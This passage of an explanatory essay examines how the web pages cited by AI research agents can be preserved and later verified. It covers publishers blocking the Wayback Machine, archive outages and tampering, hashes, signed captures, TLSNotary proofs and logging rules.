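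The 59% rise in four months is probably an overestimate. The May count included more crawler names than the January count, and the reporters had also checked additional sites by hand. Some of the 141 new sites may therefore have already been blocking the Archive in January.

Both counts also include sites that disallow a crawler called "ia_archiver-web.archive.org", which Graham says the Wayback Machine does not use. The reporters included that name because publishers who list it evidently mean to block the Archive, but a site that lists only that name has not blocked the Archive's crawler. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) has a similar problem, since its figure of 23 major news sites comes from a count of sites that block "ia_archiverbot", another name that Graham says is not in use.

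A few companies account for most of the blocking. About 80% of the sites in the January count belonged to USA Today Co., the largest newspaper publisher in the United States. Many of the later ones belong to four other chains: McClatchy, Advance Local, MediaNews Group and Tribune Publishing. One decision by a chain can block the Archive from hundreds of local papers.

Publishers also differ in what they restrict. The New York Times has used technical barriers against the Internet Archive's crawler since late 2025, so its block does not depend on the Archive obeying robots.txt. The Guardian lets the crawler in but keeps its articles out of the Archive's API and filters them from the Wayback Machine's public pages. A reviewer can't open the archived Guardian articles today, but copies may survive for later use.

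Archives also have gaps for reasons other than blocking. According to the Wikipedia article *Wayback Machine*, the number of snapshots of news publications fell by 87% between May and October 2025 because of trouble with archiving projects. In beSpacific's *Way Back Machine and delayed indexing of pages* (2025), Graham explains that the Archive's indexes had not kept up with its crawlers. A snapshot may therefore exist even if a search doesn't find it.

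Losing news snapshots matters most to a reviewer when a publisher edits a story without saying so. EFF, an American digital rights group, says the Internet Archive is often the only source that shows such edits. If an AI quotes a figure that the newspaper later corrects, the reviewer needs the old version to see that the AI copied it accurately.

The effect on AI citations may be smaller than the counts suggest, because many news sites also block the bots that AI systems use for live searches, which makes those systems less likely to cite them. But AI systems still cite paywalled and restricted articles, which are now the least likely to have a snapshot.

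### The publishers' reasons and the Archive's reply

Publishers say they are protecting their work from AI companies. Many have blocked AI crawlers on their own sites and see the Wayback Machine as a way around the block. A New York Times spokesperson told The Next Web (*News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine*) that AI companies were using Times articles on the Archive, in violation of copyright, to compete with the newspaper. Robert Hahn, The Guardian's head of business affairs, was most worried about the Archive's programming interface, which gives software access to a large, well-organized collection of text.

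Publishers also have commercial reasons to block web archives. *News sites are locking out the Internet Archive* (2026) mentions readers who use archived copies to get around paywalls, and publishers who want to sell their back catalogs to AI companies. A free archived copy reduces what readers and AI companies would pay.

The Internet Archive says the concern about scraping is unfounded. It limits how fast anyone can download pages, watches for abuse and has offered to work with publishers. Graham describes the Wayback Machine as "collateral damage" in a conflict between publishers and AI companies. No publisher has confirmed to Deck and Tameez that an AI company scraped its articles from the Wayback Machine.

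Calling publishers' worries "unfounded" is too strong, though, because a 2023 Washington Post analysis, cited by The Next Web, found data from the Internet Archive in major AI training sets. The Archive's better argument is that its crawlers and its public interface are separate. A publisher worried about bulk downloads could still let the Archive save its pages but ask it to restrict access to the copies, as The Guardian has done.

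The newspapers lose something too. Graham recalls visiting the New York Times a few weeks before a 2026 podcast. A senior researcher there thanked him for the Wayback Machine and said it had material that the staff could not find in the newspaper's own archives.

Some newsrooms may start to keep better copies themselves. The Internet Archive and two journalism organizations have begun training newsrooms in digital preservation and hope to reach 300 by the end of 2027, according to Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026). A newsroom's private archive would help a reviewer only if the newspaper agreed to open it.

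### When the archive turns readers away

Later in 2026, readers began to complain that the Wayback Machine was blocking them. The Internet Archive confirmed this in a blog post titled "An Update on Wayback Machine Access". After waves of automated traffic hit the service, staff added protections that answer suspicious requests with a 429 ("too many requests") error. "Those protections sometimes catch real people by mistake," the Archive wrote in the post, which does not give the number of people affected.

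Publishers want the Archive to stop bots from downloading its collection, but stricter limits will also block more of the people and programs that use it to check sources.

Blocked lookups could also distort studies of AI citations. Rao and colleagues treat a dead link without a snapshot as likely fabricated. If a program sends thousands of lookups, receives 429 errors and records them as "no snapshot", it will label real pages as fabricated. A checker should record a refused lookup as unknown and try again later.

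The Archive has also gone offline. A data breach and a denial-of-service attack brought it down on October 9, 2024. Warren (2024) reported in *The Internet Archive is back as a read-only service after cyberattacks* that it returned the following week in a read-only state. In November 2025, failed network equipment took the Wayback Machine offline again.

### Could someone save every page an AI cites?

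The amount of material would be large but not impossible to archive. If AI research agents wrote a million reports a day (an invented number), they would cite 41 million links a day at the OpenAI agent's average of 41 per report, or 113 million at the Google agent's average of 113.

The Wayback Machine, the world's largest web archive, has collected about a trillion pages in 30 years, an average of 91 million a day. Saving the sources of those million reports would therefore mean archiving pages at between half and one and a quarter times that average rate.

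Many reports would cite the same pages, which reduces the work of archiving them. The 172 million Wikipedia citations that Barham and colleagues counted point to only 87 million different addresses. But to catch content drift, an archive would have to check whether a page it already held has changed since the last copy, and save it again if so.

The storage needed depends mostly on what an archive keeps. Assuming a full copy with images takes 2 megabytes and the plain text takes 20 kilobytes, 41 million pages a day would need about 30 petabytes a year as full copies or 0.3 petabytes as text. (A petabyte is a million gigabytes.) Text alone would be enough to check most claims, but not claims about a chart or a photograph.

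Getting usable copies is harder than storing them. Barham and colleagues tried to download the source behind each of the 172 million citations and got usable text for 63 million, or 37%. Paywalls, bot tests and deleted pages caused many of the failures, and many of the links were already years old. The researchers' own limits caused other failures, since they gave each page ten seconds to load and discarded any text under 100 words. They counted words by spaces, which excludes many pages in Chinese because it is written without spaces between words.

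The 58% success rate in *Verified Misguidance* is a closer match because those pages came from AI answers. At that rate, an automatic saver would capture 24 of a report's 41 sources. A better browser would raise that number, but an archive without a subscription would still save only the headline and payment request from a paywalled page.

A person who relies on a report could save its sources through Perma.cc. On the 500-link plan, each link costs 20 cents, so a report with 41 links would cost $8.20 and one with 113 would cost $22.60. That is cheap for a legal brief or a medical guideline, but far more than most people would pay for an ordinary question. Opening each copy to check it would also take longer than reading the answer. It makes more sense to save only the few sources behind the main conclusions.

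Copyright may limit what anyone can do with the copies. EFF argues that web archiving is legal in the United States under fair use, which permits some copying without permission. It relies on the court decisions that allowed Google to scan whole books for a searchable database. But Google showed readers only short extracts from books under copyright, while the Wayback Machine shows whole pages. EFF also stresses that the Internet Archive is a nonprofit that builds no commercial AI. An AI company that saved and displayed every article it cited would have a weaker claim to fair use, and news publishers are already suing several AI companies. Copies that only auditors and courts could open would probably attract fewer objections.

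Saving everything would also create privacy problems. Some pages disappear for good reasons, such as when someone asks a website to remove their home address or an old accusation. If an AI had cited such a page even once, an automatic archive would keep a copy after the site deleted it. The list of saved pages could also reveal what users had asked. If five pages about one rare disease and one about a small-town clinic were saved within the same minute, someone could infer a lot about the user. An archive would need a way to remove copies and would have to keep its save times vague or private, although reviewers need exact times.

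Sending all of these copies to the Internet Archive would increase dependence on one nonprofit that already struggles with traffic, blocks and outages. Several archives with separate funding would be safer, and Memento lets software search them together. The reviewer could also compare their copies if anyone questioned whether a snapshot was authentic. But more archives would help much less with pages that none of them can copy. The Financial Times, for instance, blocks every bot that tries to collect its paywalled articles, according to *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive*.

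## What record can show what the AI read?

Suppose an AI's report takes a figure from a newspaper article, and two years later a reviewer finds an archived snapshot of the article with a different figure. The company that runs the AI replies that the article had the first figure when its system read it. The snapshot may not settle the dispute, because it shows the text the archive received on its own visit to the page, which may differ from the text that reached the model.

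### Problems with snapshots

AI services sometimes answer from a copy of a page that is hours or days old, so even a snapshot taken the minute the AI answered may show a version the model never received.

A snapshot may also combine several dates, because a web page consists of a main file plus images, style sheets and scripts, and an archive often copies these at different times. When someone opens the snapshot, the archive assembles the page from the copies closest in date and labels it with the main file's date. Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel (2015), in *Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented*, found that at most 38.7% of snapshots contained only parts that had existed at the same time, and at most 17.9% also had no parts missing.

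An earlier paper by the same researchers, *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (2014), includes a forecast page from December 2004 that the archive displayed with an advertising logo from January 2013. A mismatched logo doesn't affect a reviewer who is checking a sentence, and a snapshot counts as incomplete even if only one icon is missing. An article's text is usually in the main file, which has a single capture date, so the 17.9% figure overstates the risk for most citations. The risk is greater for maps, charts, and pages whose scripts load the text from a separate file.

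Outsiders can sometimes change what a snapshot shows. Lerner, Kohno and Roesner found in *Rewriting History* (2017) that a 2011 snapshot of the Reuters home page still loaded material from a domain that nobody owned anymore. They bought the domain and replaced a headline and images for everyone who opened the snapshot, although the Internet Archive's stored copy stayed the same. The Archive responded by telling browsers not to load outside material into snapshots. It also added a feature that shows when it captured each part of a page.

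Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025), in *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, found that those protections were not enough. They created web pages to test eight archives. In seven of them, including the Wayback Machine and Perma.cc, the owner of a page could change how its snapshot looked after the capture. The exception was archive.today, which keeps a page's final appearance and removes its scripts. In all eight, a website could make the archive save something other than what ordinary visitors saw. A publisher could therefore block the archives it can't manipulate, leaving reviewers with the others. The researchers reported the flaws to the archives in April 2025, and Perma.cc has released patches.

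### The archive.today case

Archive.today was the archive that best resisted outsiders, but its own operator appears to have altered some of its snapshots. In January 2026, the site began using its visitors' browsers to flood a small blog with traffic, according to Mitchsavl (2026), in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*. Wikipedia's editors were already debating what to do when evidence of the alterations emerged on February 18. In the altered snapshots, the name of the blog's owner, Jani Patokallio, had replaced an alias of the operator. Tom's Hardware reports that these pages were copies of someone else's blog post, which Patokallio had referred to.

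Two days later, English Wikipedia's editors decided to stop using archive.today, remove almost 700,000 links to it and eventually block new ones. French Wikipedia followed. An administrator declined to block the archive on all Wikimedia projects, because too many wikis used it and one wiki's decision was not enough. Removing the links cuts readers off from some sources that survive only on archive.today.

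It is unclear how far the tampering went. In the comments below Mitchsavl's article, one editor objected that a single unusual case doesn't show that the operator altered anything else. But a reviewer who has only the archive.today copy can't tell whether that copy was altered.

False claims of tampering are hard to refute for the same reason. Aturban, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, recall that in 2018 the television host Joy-Ann Reid said someone had fabricated old posts on her blog or in the Internet Archive's copies of it. The Archive denied that anyone had hacked its pages. The researchers point out that an independent record of the copies would have strengthened the Archive's case.

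### Links, quotations and stored text

The company or developer that runs an AI system can keep better evidence of what the AI read than any archive can, because its software passes the text to the model.

The weakest record is a link with a date. It takes up almost no space and helps a reviewer find the right snapshot, but it contains none of the page's content. The date should be the time of retrieval, if available. The record should also include the final address after any redirects, since a redirect may expire.

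Asking the AI the same question again won't recover the missing information. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) repeatedly asked three AI search services the same questions about consumer products. The overlap between the sources cited in repeated answers centered on about 50% for Perplexity and 30% for Gemini. OpenAI's service tended either to repeat its sources almost exactly or to cite entirely different ones.

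A developer can make links more reliable by letting an agent cite only pages it has opened. Ordinary software can enforce this by comparing the links in the answer with the log of pages the agent loaded and removing any link that isn't in the log. This rules out most invented addresses, but the agent may have opened a soft 404 or a page that doesn't support the claim. The rule also excludes some good sources, because many sites block programs but let people in.

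A quoted passage lets the reviewer immediately compare the claim with its evidence, and takes up perhaps a kilobyte. But if the model picks the passage after writing the answer, it may not be the real basis for the claim. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model received a question, its answer and the full text, and had to name the passages behind the answer. About half of the selections failed the paper's test because they were not enough to reproduce the answer. The experiment used questions about documents, not web citations, but no closer test seems to exist.

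Software can avoid invented quotations by copying the passage from the page, but a genuine quotation can still mislead if it leaves out a following sentence that limits the claim to one country or year.

Storing the full text of every page solves that problem. At 20 kilobytes per page, the same assumption as for archives, the text behind a report with 41 links takes up about 0.8 megabytes. The stored text should be exactly what the model received, because systems may shorten a long page first. Stored text leaves out images and raises the same copyright and privacy concerns as archives. The reviewer must also trust the company, which could edit the stored copy before handing it over.

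### How a hash works

A cryptographic hash can reveal such an edit. It is a short code that a program calculates from a file. The common method SHA-256 always gives 64 characters, however long the file is. Suppose a page contains only the sentence in the first row below, and somebody later adds a period:

| Text | Start of its SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | d7a8fbb307d78094 |
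| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog. | ef537f25c895bfa7 |

Adding one character to a text changes its whole hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write a different text with the same hash. A reviewer who receives the stored text can calculate its hash and compare it with the recorded one. If the two match, the text hasn't changed since the system recorded the hash.

A hash takes up 32 bytes, but the text can't be recovered from it, so the hash is useless if every copy of the page is gone. It can still help a company that doesn't want to keep copyrighted articles. The reviewer could ask the newspaper for its old version and use the hash to confirm that it is the one the AI read, provided the newspaper can supply exactly the same text.

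A dishonest company could change both the text and its hash, so the hash should go to someone else straight away. A timestamping service can certify when it received the hash without seeing the text. Aturban and colleagues explain that one such service, OriginStamp, combines each day's hashes into a single hash and records it in a Bitcoin transaction.

### Why adverts and scripts break the comparison

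Hashing the whole live page when the AI reads it and again at the review is a poor substitute for a stored copy, because the hash changes whenever the adverts do. If a script picks one of three header images at random, the hash will match on only a third of visits, even if nobody has edited the text.

The problem grows with the number of files. If each of $n$ files has an independent chance $p$ of coming back unchanged, the chance that the hash of the whole page matches is

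$$p^n$$

With 32 files and a 99% chance for each, that is only 72%.

Even archived pages, which should never change, often produce different hashes when they are downloaded again. Aturban and colleagues downloaded each of 16,627 snapshots from 17 archives 39 times over about 14 months. Although they left out most of what archives add to a page, such as banners, 88% of the snapshots produced more than one hash, and about one in six of those gave a different hash every time. Some pages had scripts that chose images at random. Others changed because the archive loaded a different copy of an image or because a security service rewrote the email addresses on the page. In one case, the researchers' own visit prompted the Internet Archive to fetch a missing image, which appeared on the page the next day.

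Hashing only the readable text works better. Sielinski, who works at a marketing firm, hashed the text of pages that AI search services had cited, daily for nine days. The great majority of the most cited websites showed no change from one day to the next. Runner's World changed every day in the Perplexity data, which Sielinski attributes to adverts or other material that the server generates for each visit. But the study marked a website as changed if one of its cited pages had a new hash, so a site with many cited pages was more likely to be marked.

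Matching hashes rule out a change in the text. If the hashes differ, someone should check what changed, because a rotating advert is enough to change a web page's hash. For an AI citation, it is most useful to hash the text the model received and, separately, the passage it relied on. The reviewer then checks a stored file instead of the live page, so changing adverts don't affect the result.

### Signed captures

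A signed capture adds evidence of who saved a page and when. The WACZ format packs everything a browser received from a web page into one file, with a list of hashes for the contents. Kreymer, Cushman and Summers, in *WACZ Signing and Verification*, set out how to sign it:

1. The software hashes the list of hashes, so that one code covers the whole capture.
2. A signing service signs that code with a secret key tied to its domain name.
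3. A separate timestamping service signs the result with the time.

A reviewer's software checks the contents against the hashes and then verifies both signatures. It also checks that the stated capture time is within ten minutes of the timestamp. Any later edit to the file would make the check fail.

The signature can't show what the website's server sent. Kreymer and colleagues say that their method requires trust in the program that made the capture, and possibly in an outside observer that signs the capture. An AI company that signs its own captures could alter a page before signing it. An outside service could fetch the page itself, but it might receive a different version from the one that reached the model.

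The cost is moderate. Certificates for domain names are available free, but someone has to run a secure signing service and store full captures, which take up far more space than text. The format has had at least one public trial. Webrecorder's *An update on the WACZ format* (2023) reports that Starling Lab signed a capture of a tweet that appeared in an Associated Press article, so readers could check the lab's signature even if the author deleted the tweet.

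### Proof of what a server sent

Web browsers already check that a page comes from the right server, but a recording of the exchange can't prove this to a third person, as TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. The server attaches a check code to each message using a secret key it shares with the browser, so the browser could have written both the message and the code.

TLSNotary is software that adds a verifier to the connection between a server and the program requesting a page. The verifier and the program each hold part of the key, so the program can't forge the server's reply alone. A reviewer who comes two years later can't take part in the original connection, so a notary acts as the verifier and signs a statement. The reviewer then has to trust the notary, as TLSNotary (2026) points out for all such statements.

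This record takes far more resources to produce than the others. The TLSNotary project expected an upgrade planned for 2025 to reduce the upload for a 100-kilobyte page to about 39 megabytes. At that rate, a report with 41 such pages would need 1.6 gigabytes of uploads to prove the origin of about 4 megabytes of content.

In a simpler version, the verifier relays the encrypted traffic between the program and the server, then checks a proof that the page matches that traffic. TLSNotary's *Proxy Mode* lists the remaining risks: an attacker who controls the network between the verifier and the website could impersonate the site, and an outside verifier could collude with whoever requested the page. For public web pages, which need no secrecy, the simpler version is probably the better choice.

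TLSNotary isn't ready for routine use on every citation. It supports version 1.2 of the web's encryption standard but not 1.3. According to the roadmap of PSE, its developer, work on 1.3 was on hold and a production release was due in the second half of 2026. Even a perfect proof of what the server sent wouldn't show that the page was true or that the AI read it correctly.

### Addresses that keep their content

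Most of this is unnecessary when a source gives each version its own permanent address. Wikipedia does this for every revision of an article, so a link to the revision the AI read would have shown whether it mentioned Petoskey. arXiv's version numbers solve the same problem for the revised paper on phantom citations. An AI system could cite these addresses wherever a site offers them, with almost no extra work.

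*Evidence Records for Public-Record Changes* (2026) describes a database of changes to public records that combines version numbers with hashes. Each edition has its own identifier, and another identifier always leads to the newest edition. Old editions stay online with a notice that names their successor. The server sends each record with its SHA-256 hash, so a reader can check a cited record with a single request.

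Another design puts the file's hash in its address, so the reader's software can detect when the server returns a different file. Aturban and colleagues note that this works for single files and some structured data, but nobody has extended it to complete web pages. Neither version numbers nor hashes keep a file online, and even institutions that promise permanence sometimes close. Macgregor and Davidson cite a study in which 6.2% of the research data repositories in a large registry had shut down.

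The C2PA standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches a signed history to an image, video or document. This history can show whose software made the file and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether its contents are true. An AI report with valid C2PA data could still give the wrong birthplace for Shannon, and the signature would not preserve the pages the report cites.

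### What AI companies return and keep

Among the developer tools described at the start, Anthropic's web fetch tool returns enough information for a developer to build most of the records above. According to the companies' documentation, none of the tools from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google adds an outside timestamp or a signed capture of the page.

The material a company returns may not stay available for long. According to its 2025 documentation, OpenAI stored responses from its main developer interface for 30 days by default. A developer who wants evidence for a review in two years should therefore save it when the answer arrives.

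Users of chat products have fewer options, but they can often export their conversations. The exports that Amani and colleagues collected were detailed enough to distinguish between links that came from search results and links the model had generated from memory. That helps a reviewer judge whether a dead link was invented, but it doesn't replace a copy of the page.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, to log events automatically. Providers and the organizations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The logs have to help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. The Act specifies minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, and those contents don't include retrieved web pages.

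A regulator could argue that an AI system's sources belong in the log if a bad source could cause harm, but the Act doesn't say so. Most research assistants are not high-risk systems anyway. A log kept for only six months also can't be used in a review two years later. The logging duties for uses such as hiring were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to delay them until December 2, 2027.

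Citation rules focus on the AI's answer. Since its 2025 edition, *The Bluebook*, the main guide to legal citation in the United States, has told authors to save a PDF of any AI output they cite. The American Psychological Association suggests putting long AI responses in an appendix. Both practices preserve the AI's answer and its links, but not the linked pages.

### A review two years later

Nobody seems to have tested a full set of these records with real reviewers over several years. The following example shows how the parts could work together.

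A city council asks a research agent for a report on lead in school drinking water. The report will have 41 links, five of them to sources that support its main conclusions.

1. **Retrieval.** Each time the agent opens a page, the software saves the requested address, the final address, the time and the exact text that the model receives. It hashes the text and sends the hash to an outside timestamping service.
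2. **Writing.** The software removes any link to a page the agent didn't open. It copies the supporting passage for each claim from the stored text.
3. **Checking.** A second program compares each claim with its passage. One such tool, SemanticCite, reached a weighted accuracy of 84%, according to Rao and colleagues, so a council employee also reads the five main sources in full.
4. **Saving.** An outside service makes signed captures of those five sources. The council stores all the records for as long as someone could challenge the report, and limits who can open them.
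5. **Review.** Two years later, a parent disputes the report. A reviewer verifies the hashes and timestamps, reads the passages and then opens the live pages to see whether anything has changed.

The text and hashes for 41 pages take up less than a megabyte. The five signed captures add about 10 megabytes, at 2 megabytes each. Server proofs for the same five pages would require uploading nearly 200 megabytes at TLSNotary's rate, so the council leaves them out.

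With a ten-year half-life, the reviewer can expect about five of the 41 links to be dead. The records help with those links and with several less obvious problems:

| What the reviewer faces | What helps |
|---|---|
| A link leads to a 404 error, and the AI may have invented it | The log of opened pages and the stored text |
| The page loads but gives a different lead level | The stored text from the day of the report |
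| The quoted passage leaves out an important condition | The full text around the passage |
| The parent suspects that the council edited the stored text | The hash with its outside timestamp |
| A publisher denies that its page ever contained the figure | The signed capture from an outside service |
| The parent doesn't trust that service either | A server proof, which the council didn't make |
| The source was wrong from the start | Another source, such as the original water tests |
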